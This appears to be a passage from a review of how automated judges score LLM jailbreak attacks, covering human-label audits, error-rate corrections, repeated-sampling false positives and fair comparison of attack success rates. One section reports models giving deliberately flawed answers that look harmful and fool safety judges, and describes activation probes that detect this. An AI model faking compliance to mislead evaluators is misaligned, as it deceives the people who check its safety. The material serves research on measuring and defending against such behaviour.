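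A badly chosen cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" could produce such results even if the judge's scores were informative. To rule this out, the researchers calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the area ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, so no cutoff would have made it a good judge of these answers.

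### How the selection of answers affects accuracy

People labelled only answers that a fifth judge, the small trained version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, so the audit can't show how many real successes that judge missed. The fifth judge also filtered out refusals, so recognising those didn't count towards the other four judges' scores.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, and 900 are plain refusals that every judge recognises. StrongREJECT flags the other 100, and another judge is right about 55 of them. That judge is 55% accurate on the labelled answers but 95.5% on all 1,000. The near-chance results describe contested answers, so the paper overstates them when it says that judges in adversarial evaluations generally perform no better than a coin flip. Still, the contested answers largely determine the success rate, and being able to recognise refusals does little to help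 a judge classify them.

The selection also gave the four judges an unusually difficult set of harmless answers, since StrongREJECT had wrongly judged every one harmful. If judges share errors, the others will misjudge many of these answers too. The paper instead attributes the low accuracy to shifts in the kind of answer, including distortions caused by attacks. But attacks can't explain the 45% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, because the requests in that test were unaltered.

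People confirmed only about 22% of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged (1,437 of 6,642). The paper lists 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but it appears to have swapped the percentages, because 1,437 is 22% of the total and the paper also reports fewer answers at the higher harm ratings.

That precision is surprisingly low for an evaluator that did so well in 2024, but the number of attempts may explain much of it. Best-of-N used up to 10,000 attempts per request. Suppose 50 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the judge flags 40 of them along with 1.5% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 149 harmless answers, so its precision is 21%.

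The 22% is pooled across attacks and gives most weight to those with the most labelled answers, so it may not match the precision for any particular attack. But false positives were probably common for most attacks. The balanced subset contains 1,373 harmful answers, 96% of all those found. If the researchers balanced each combination of model and attack by discarding the surplus, harmful answers can rarely have outnumbered harmless ones by much.

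### Audits with other samples

Other audits have reported much better results for some of the same judges. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama-Guard-3 matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers. All five errors were false positives.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 answers, including extra cases where automatic judges had disagreed. They found 108 too ambiguous or partial to call safe or harmful. On the other 132, Llama-Guard matched the human label 77% of the time and GPT-4o 78%.

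In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on two existing sets of human labels. The first set has 400 answers, including refusals, and the HarmBench classifier judged 88.3% of them correctly. The best judge, JADES, reached 92.3%, though its developers had also created that dataset.

| Judge | Study | Answers that people labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---:|
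| HarmBench classifier | Mu | 400 answers, including refusals | 88.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Answers flagged by StrongREJECT, unaltered requests, two models | 45% and 58% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | 97 answers | 94.8% |
| Llama-Guard | *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | 132 clear cases, with extra judge disagreements | 77% |

The absence of refusals can't explain all of this variation. Mu's second set contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them explicit refusals, and JADES judged 95.2% of them correctly. The results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* must also have other causes, such as the concentration of StrongREJECT's errors in the sample, different target models or different labelling rules.

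A judge can have high accuracy and still count many failed attempts as successes. Only 73 of the 330 answers in Mu's second set were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate. We can calculate from its other scores that it flagged about 85 answers as successful, of which 55 were, so more than a third of the successes it counted were false.

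Agreement was higher still in *AttentionSwitch* (2026), where a judge called WildGuard matched a human annotator on 525 of 540 answers (97%). But two-thirds of those answers were to harmless prompts. On the 180 answers to harmful prompts, agreement was 96%, and many of those answers were probably refusals, because five of the six systems tested had some kind of defence.

An audit by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI found the opposite error. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) labelled 600 attempts on commercial models, including many that their automatic evaluators had counted as failures. Their system counts an attempt as successful only if the answer passes separate thresholds for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content.

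The automatic system agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. By these percentages, people found about 245 successes, while the system found 187 of them and added 8 false positives. Its precision was about 96%, but it undercounted the successes by a fifth.

The share of successes that the system missed also depends on the sample. For the two models with many successful attacks, Timm and colleagues chose similar numbers of flagged and unflagged attempts. In a test where most attempts go unflagged, the system could miss a larger share of the real successes. The labellers were also not experts in the subjects of the requests, such as biology, where the system missed a third of the successes they identified.

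### Optimisation and the ranking of attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tracked results over the course of the attacks. People found flagged answers harmful about as often late in an attack as early on, and judge scores did not rise consistently. The paper concludes that attacks don't consistently make outputs more harmful.

The selection of answers again limits that conclusion. Suppose an attack raises the share of answers that StrongREJECT flags from 5% to 50%, and one in five flagged answers is harmful both before and after the attack. The human ratings of flagged answers stay flat, but harmful answers rise from 1% to 10% of all answers. According to the paper's appendix, the filter probably removed many refusals, which would explain why the harm ratings were already high at the start. These results fit better with its suggestion that attacks mainly overcome refusals without making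 the answers themselves more harmful.

False positives can also change which attack looks best. In one case, apparently on Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N went from the highest success rate to the lowest when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. Best-of-N makes many attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags even one answer, so each attempt is another chance for a false positive. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

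An inaccurate judge can still rank conditions correctly if its errors affect them all about equally. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) checked this by having an annotator label 250 answers from four conditions, and the annotator agreed with the judge on 80%. Using the human labels instead would raise the baseline success rate by 7.2 points and change the others by between −3.4 and +3.4 points. The main conclusions held, but the gap between the baseline and one other condition would change by 10.6 points, enough to reverse a smaller difference.

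The judge can also make two models look more alike than they are. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models built from the same pretraining run agreed much more closely on which requests they failed than models from separate runs on the same data. Models from the same run also give nearly identical answers, so WildGuard, the study's judge, could make the same mistake on both.

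Chang and colleagues labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves. The correlation between two models' failures was higher if they came from the same run, by 0.203 using WildGuard's labels and by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) using the human labels. The human labels therefore also support the main finding, although WildGuard may have exaggerated the effect.

Comparing a model's rates of unsafe answers with and without an attack has a similar weakness, because subtracting one rate from the other removes the judge's errors only if they are equally common in both conditions. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for eight open-weight models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, using a group of automated judges. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. But three of the larger models appeared safer under attack than without it,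 and the authors list the judges' behaviour among the possible explanations. They also found that the judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe.

### When judges agree and are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tested whether judges are more likely to be right when they agree, using a concordance score. If p is the share of judges that call an answer harmful, the score is

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

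where a term with p = 0 or 1 − p = 0 counts as zero. With four judges, S is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one and 0 if they split evenly.

The researchers averaged this score for each request and compared it with the judges' accuracy. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people. The judges' average scores didn't clearly correlate with human ratings either.

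The judges' errors overlapped strongly in another test, which measured each judge's accuracy on the answers that all the others had got wrong. Three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right about only 17% to 30% of these answers. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. The researchers collected 971 of the most difficult answers in JudgeStressTest, a test set for future judges.

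To find requests that were easier to judge, they also ranked the 100 requests by the judges' average accuracy and kept the top 41 as a benchmark called ReliableBench. Accuracy on this subset was 70%, up from 57% according to the main text or 53% according to a figure caption.

The 70% is probably too optimistic for new answers. The researchers chose the 41 requests because the judges had done well on them, and some of that success may have been luck. They checked that these requests were easier to judge across different models and attacks, but used the same labels as for the selection. Even at 70%, the judges misjudged about three in ten of the labelled answers. Restricting a benchmark to requests that are easy to judge may also leave out important kinds of harm, and a model's result on those 41 requests may not apply to the rest.

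### Answers that only sound harmful

The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* recorded whether a model complied with a request, so an answer could count as harmful even if its code wouldn't run or its instructions wouldn't work. A definition that also required the content to work would lower StrongREJECT's precision further and would require expert labellers.

The distinction matters if a chat model gives a false answer on purpose. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) instructed more than 80 models to answer harmful requests with text that looked harmful but was deliberately flawed. They removed the refusals and gave the remaining answers to eight judges.

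More capable models generally produced more convincing fakes, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled every judge, even StrongREJECT, which was designed to recognise empty answers. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, and a good fake can be both. The original LlamaGuard did best, but Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to miss harmful content in general.

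Whether such an answer counts as a successful attack again depends on the classes. If they are "refuses" and "complies", the output has changed class, at least on the surface. If they are "harmful" and "harmless", the model has given an acceptable answer and the judge has misclassified it.

The models wrote these fakes on instruction, so the test shows that they can produce fakes but not how often they do. In a separate experiment, Panfilov and colleagues gave models an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking, with an example of each. Some models often chose to fake, while others, including GPT-5, almost never did. The rates varied widely even within model families, and the researchers found no clear cause. Offering faking as an option may have made it more common than in an ordinary jailbreak test.

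There is some evidence that models give safe answers that look like compliance even when they aren't offered that choice. Panfilov and colleagues quote evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic in which a model did this, causing errors in the automatic scoring.

Ordinary human labelling may not catch these answers. In one example, the model QwQ-32B described how to make two chemicals that don't exist. A labeller without the relevant expertise might rate this as full compliance. If an automated judge makes the same mistake, their agreement would count as evidence that the judge is accurate.

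Panfilov and colleagues therefore looked for signs of dishonesty in the models' internal activations. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take these activations as input, on statements that the model had presented honestly or dishonestly. To test the probes on answers they could confirm were false, they used maths problems rewritten around harmful themes. If a model had solved the harmless version of a problem but gave a wrong answer after being instructed to deceive, they counted the answer as deliberately wrong.

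The probe for QwQ-32B had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96%, while the probe for the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 8%. On harmful requests, probes for three models with about 32 billion parameters flagged more than 99% of the fake answers, compared with fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary harmless requests. These two sets of answers differed in both the topic and the instruction to deceive, so a probe that only detected harmful topics could also have done well. The maths test is better evidence because its honest and dishonest answers both had harmful themes.

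GPT-5 did about as well as the probes on the maths problems when it read the models' written reasoning along with their answers. Evaluators can use probes only if they have access to a model's activations, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models. The probes also stopped giving a useful signal for models whose written reasoning did not reflect how they reached their answers.

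## Correcting and comparing attack success rates

An evaluator can have people label a sample of outputs, estimate how often the scoring classifier errs, and correct the success rate for those errors. The algebra is simple, but the error rates can change with the attack, the target model and the number of attempts.

### From the observed rate to the true one

Let R be the classifier's recall and F its false-positive rate, which is the share it flags of the outputs that are not real successes. If α is the true success rate, the observed rate p is

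p = Rα + F(1 − α).

Solving for α gives

α = (p − F) / (R − F).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges.

Suppose a judge with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 flags 30% of outputs. The true success rate is then (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 23.5%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 235 are real successes. The judge flags 224 of them, along with 76 of the other 765.

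If the attack produces odd outputs that raise the false-positive rate to 0.25 while recall stays the same, the same observed 30% implies a true rate of 0.05 / 0.70 = 7.1%. An evaluator who still assumed a false-positive rate of 0.10 would report more than three times the true rate.

The formula also corrects for false positives caused by changed inputs. In the invented test of 1,000 attacks on a translator, the classifier had 80% recall and flagged 150 (20%) of the 750 attacks that had not made the translator fail. The formula corrects the observed success rate of 35% to 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%, the true rate. This works only if the labellers compare each translation with the altered source instead of reading only the French.

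*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the estimator needs a judge that does better than guessing, with a recall higher than its false-positive rate. The estimator can also return impossible values if the judge's error rates were measured on a different kind of output from the one being scored. Maple and colleagues report that the judges in their jailbreak benchmark missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, even a model that never gave an unsafe answer would score 37.9%, but the benchmark's average under attack was 18.65%, which the formula corrects to −42%. Unless the benchmark calculates its rates in some other way, the responses used to test the judges must have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark itself.

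A judge that flags nothing causes a different problem. If it has no false positives, the formula returns zero whatever the judge's recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a judge, which checked AI agents handling transactions. The paper concludes that a count of zero can't put an upper limit on the true rate without human labels, since a judge that misses every failure also reports zero.

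### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did for jailbreaks. In the example with a false-positive rate of 0.10, precision is 224 out of 300, or 74.5%, and the corrected rate is 22.4%. This is slightly below the true 23.5% because the correction leaves out successes that the judge missed. The corrected rate always equals recall times the true rate, so with a recall of 50% it would be half the true rate.

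Precision also depends on how common real successes are:

precision = Rα / [Rα + F(1 − α)].

A judge with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 has a precision of 86% when 40% of outputs are real successes, but only 33% when 5% are. If an evaluator measures precision on a weak target with the 40% rate and uses it to correct the result for a stronger target with the 5% rate, the corrected rate will be too high. The judge labels 14.3% of the stronger target's outputs as successes, and multiplying by 0.86 gives 12.3%, more than twice the true rate.

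Unlike precision, recall and the false-positive rate don't change just because successes become rarer, which is a good reason to report the false-positive rate as well. Mu includes it because false positives directly inflate the success rate. But an attack can change both recall and the false-positive rate by changing the kind of output, so people should label outputs from the same attack and target. For example, the 71% precision for the translation attack ACT can't be used to correct a rival attack's success rate.

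### Four judges and one set of answers

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three general language models prompted to act as judges, using 596 responses that people had already labelled for the HarmBench benchmark. From the published figures, we can calculate the last two columns and the number of responses that people labelled harmful, which was about 270 (45.3%).

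| Judge | Precision | Recall | Rate the judge reports | Rate times precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The precision correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses very few harmful responses. It moves the other three classifiers' estimates further from the true rate, because their main error is missing harmful responses. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four, yet its estimate is less than a fifth of the true rate.

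The Rogan–Gladen estimator would return 45.3% for every judge here only because the error rates come from the same responses. On new responses, it would be nearly useless for Qwen2.5-3B. That judge's recall exceeds its false-positive rate by only about 5 percentage points, so a one-point change in the observed rate would move the corrected rate by 19 points.

These results don't describe language-model judges in general, because the three language models were small (roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters) and Gao ran them in a compressed 4-bit form with a short, untuned prompt. Gao acknowledges that the prompt's wording may explain some of the low recall. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage, since its developers collected these responses to validate it.

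The classifier's precision would be much lower for an attack that rarely works. It flagged about 16% of the harmless responses, so if only 5% of responses were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 83.5% to 24%.

### How many outputs people need to label

A corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose the judge scores n outputs, and people label m₁ real successes and m₀ other outputs to measure its error rates. The variance that Lee and colleagues give is approximately

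[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + α²R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R − F)².

The terms in the numerator are the uncertainties in the observed rate, the false-positive rate and the recall. Dividing by (R − F)² enlarges all three when the judge is poor.

With 1,000 outputs and 100 labels of each kind, the estimate of 23.5% has a 95% interval of about 17% to 30%. An interval based on the raw count alone runs from 27% to 33% and excludes the true rate. If the false-positive rate is 0.25, the estimate of 7.1% has an interval from 0% to 19%, so the attack may not have worked at all.

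The number of labels needed therefore depends on the judge. With very many automatic verdicts and a judge's false-positive rate of 0.10, an interval ten points wide requires about 235 labels, half of them for real successes. At a rate of 0.25, it requires about 1,000.

Lee and colleagues give a figure of about 200 labels for a judge with a recall of 0.9, a false-positive rate of 0.3 and an observed rate of 30%. This figure shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because the observed rate equals the false-positive rate. The estimated true rate is therefore zero, and cutting off the impossible negative values shortens the interval. If the same judge had an observed rate of 50%, an interval of that width would require almost 900 labels.

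Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the labels between real successes and failed attacks. Most attacks fail, so the false-positive rate usually contributes most of the uncertainty. For the judge that reports a 30% success rate with a false-positive rate of 0.10, their rule assigns about 3.3 times as many labels to failed attacks as to real successes, which reduces the total from 235 to about 170.

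But nobody knows which outputs are real successes before labelling them, so an evaluator might instead label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs, which can bias the result. In the same example, about 25 of the flagged outputs would be false positives, and about 98 of the unflagged outputs would be correct rejections. Pooling the two groups gives a false-positive rate of 21% instead of 10%, and the formula then returns a true rate of only 12%.

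The remedy is to weight the success rate in each group by that group's share of all outputs. People would confirm 74.5% of the flagged outputs, which make up 30% of the total, and find real successes in about 1.7% of the other 70%. The true rate is therefore 0.30 × 0.745 + 0.70 × 0.017 = 23.5%. The precision correction includes only the first term of this sum.

Both groups need a fair number of labels. If precision is around 70%, labelling 80 successes gives a margin of error of about ten points, as in the French readings of ACT's translations. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 320 labels. Finding no missed successes among 100 unflagged outputs is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%. If 70% of outputs are unflagged, those misses could add two points to the true rate.

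### Combining human labels with automatic verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge's average error without estimating its recall. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The PPI estimate is

judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs − (judge's rate on the labelled outputs − human rate on the labelled outputs).

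Suppose the judge flags 30% of the unlabelled outputs as successes. Of 200 outputs that people labelled, the judge flags 62 (31%) and people count 48 (24%) as successes. The judge's rate is 7 points too high on these, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled outputs is 30% − 7% = 23%.

The method assumes that the human labels are correct and that the labelled outputs are a random sample of all the outputs under evaluation, not just the flagged or most interesting ones. The usual formulas for the margin of error also assume that outputs are independent, which is doubtful when an attack makes hundreds of attempts at the same request. In that case, it is safer to sample whole requests rather than individual outputs.

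A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge receives:

human rate on the labelled outputs + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs − judge's rate on the labelled outputs).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The value of λ that minimises the variance is closer to zero for a poor judge.

The table shows 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the two versions of the running example, calculated with the paper's variance formulas. People label a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 outputs. The attack success rate according to the judge is 30%, and the judge's recall is 0.95.

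| Method | False-positive rate 0.10, true rate 23.5% | False-positive rate 0.25, true rate 7.1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels only | ±5.9 | ±3.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.7 | ±8.4 |
| PPI | ±4.1 | ±6.0 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±3.7 | ±3.3 |

With the better judge, all three methods improve on human labels alone. With the worse judge, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI do worse than human labels alone, despite using the judge's 9,800 additional verdicts, and PPI++ improves on them very little.

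Lee and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to have a lower variance than human labels alone. A judge was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes must be at least 85% accurate for the correction to lower the variance below that of human labels alone, even when the true rate is 50%.

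They still prefer Rogan–Gladen because it works even when successes are more or less common in the labelled set than in the test. Suppose half the labelled outputs are real successes, and the judge has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. The judge flags 52.5% of the labelled outputs, which is 2.5 points too high. If it then flags 30% of the test outputs, PPI would subtract the same 2.5 points and give 27.5%, while Rogan–Gladen would give the true rate of 23.5%.

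This advantage disappears if the attack changes the judge's recall or false-positive rate, because both methods then give wrong estimates when they use old labels. A fresh random sample from the attack under test avoids both problems, and PPI++ is usually the better choice when you have one.

### Many attempts at one request

False positives accumulate when a request counts as a success if the judge flags any of several outputs, as with Best-of-N. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false success in K attempts, assuming that errors are independent, as

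1 − (1 − F)^K.

With a false-positive rate of 1% and 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false positive is 63%. An attack that never produced a harmful answer would therefore have a reported success rate of 63%, compared with 1% for a single attempt.

The correction must use error rates for whole requests too. Suppose the judge flags at least one output for 70% of requests. With a single-output recall of 0.95 and false-positive rate of 0.01, the formula gives a true rate of 73%. But the false-positive rate for a whole request is 0.63. The recall for a whole request is about 0.98 if each successful request has one harmful output among the 100, because the judge can miss that output and still flag the request for a harmless one. These whole-request rates give a true rate of about 19%. *Catching One in Five* warns of this kind of mismatch in its own correction, which combined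 a recall for types of error with a rate for single turns of a conversation.

Requiring more than one flagged output reduces false successes. With 100 attempts and a false-positive rate of 1%, a request with no harmful outputs has a 26% chance of at least two flags and an 8% chance of at least three. But the evaluator will miss requests for which the attack produced only one harmful answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* advises collecting several flagged outputs, which raises the chance that at least one is actually harmful. If precision is 33% and errors are independent, that chance is 33% with one flagged output and 1 − 0.67⁵, or about 87%, with five. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that correcting for precision often reduced the success rate less for repeated sampling than for single attempts, because most runs contained several harmful outputs.

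But errors on the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. A chat model may give nearly the same harmless answer many times, and the judge may misclassify it each time. In the extreme case, the flagged outputs for a request are either all real successes or all false positives, so five of them still give only a 33% chance of a real success.

False successes also accumulate more slowly when the judge's errors on the same request are correlated. If the judge always misreads the answers to 1% of requests and never errs on the rest, 100 attempts produce false successes on only 1% of requests, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent. The average false-positive rate is 1% in both cases, so people need to label several outputs from the same request to tell them apart.

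### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and measurement validity requires that each rate measure its quantity accurately. A confidence interval can't make up for a failure of either condition, because it accounts only for sampling error.

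One of their examples of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open-weight model. A method called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 0.89, and GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, had 0.31. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers per request and chose the most promising, while GCG produced one. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 would contain at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. A fairer test would also sample 392 answers per request for GCG.

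Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the success rate for a single answer stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose as the settings became more random.

This can happen because randomness spreads the successes over more requests. If a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the others, both rates are 20%. If it instead complies with each request 20% of the time, the single-answer rate is still 20%, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 attempts.

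They then tested whether elaborate attacks do better than asking repeatedly. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unaltered requests from an earlier study, 50 times each, with very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best attack in the earlier study had reached 88%, and most others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

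The 83% may also include accumulated false positives, because Chouldechova and colleagues assumed a perfect judge in this part of their argument. With a false-positive rate of just 1%, 50 attempts would produce a false success for 39% of harmless requests. An attack with 50 attempts still needs a baseline with 50 attempts, but that baseline's success rate is uncertain.

The choice of requests can also make a success rate misleading. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's rules restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests and found that complying with one would clearly break the rules, complying with two would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence of how easily the models can be made to break the rules. Requests in one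 category may also be easier than those in another, so a higher success rate in one category doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more vulnerable to that kind of misuse.

Even with the same requests and the same number of attempts, the judge can create a difference between two equally vulnerable models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The observed rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. We can work out the error rates behind them:

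| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Observed rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% |

Differences in the judge's error rates can also distort a comparison between two attacks on one model, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that the weaker attack can even come out ahead. Reporting the judge's accuracy for each model would not reveal this problem. Suppose attack A truly succeeds 30% of the time and attack B succeeds 20% of the time. If the judge has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 on A's outputs, A's observed success rate is 27.5%. If the judge's recall is 0.95 and its false-positive rate is 0.25 on B's outputs, B's observed success rate is 39%.

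Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two older Anthropic models. According to a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a language-model judge, it succeeded 64% of the time against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet. If both judges were meant to measure the same kind of success, at least one must have ranked the models wrongly.

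Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and attack. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that using one set of error rates for both sides of a comparison can make the result worse than leaving it uncorrected. Fiedler compared how accurately two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions with known answers and no attack involved. The judge was a model called Mistral Large. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

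| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---:|---:|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the gap between the judge's recall and its false-positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Applying the same error rates to both models made Gemma look 33 points worse after correction, when it was better. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

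The maths results show that close comparisons need caution. Shared error rates produced a confident difference between the two models where almost none existed, even though the judge's quality did not clearly differ between them. Fiedler recommends reporting recall, the false-positive rate and the gap between them for each model, with confidence intervals. If the gap is small or differs between models, he advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the estimator with the most favourable result.
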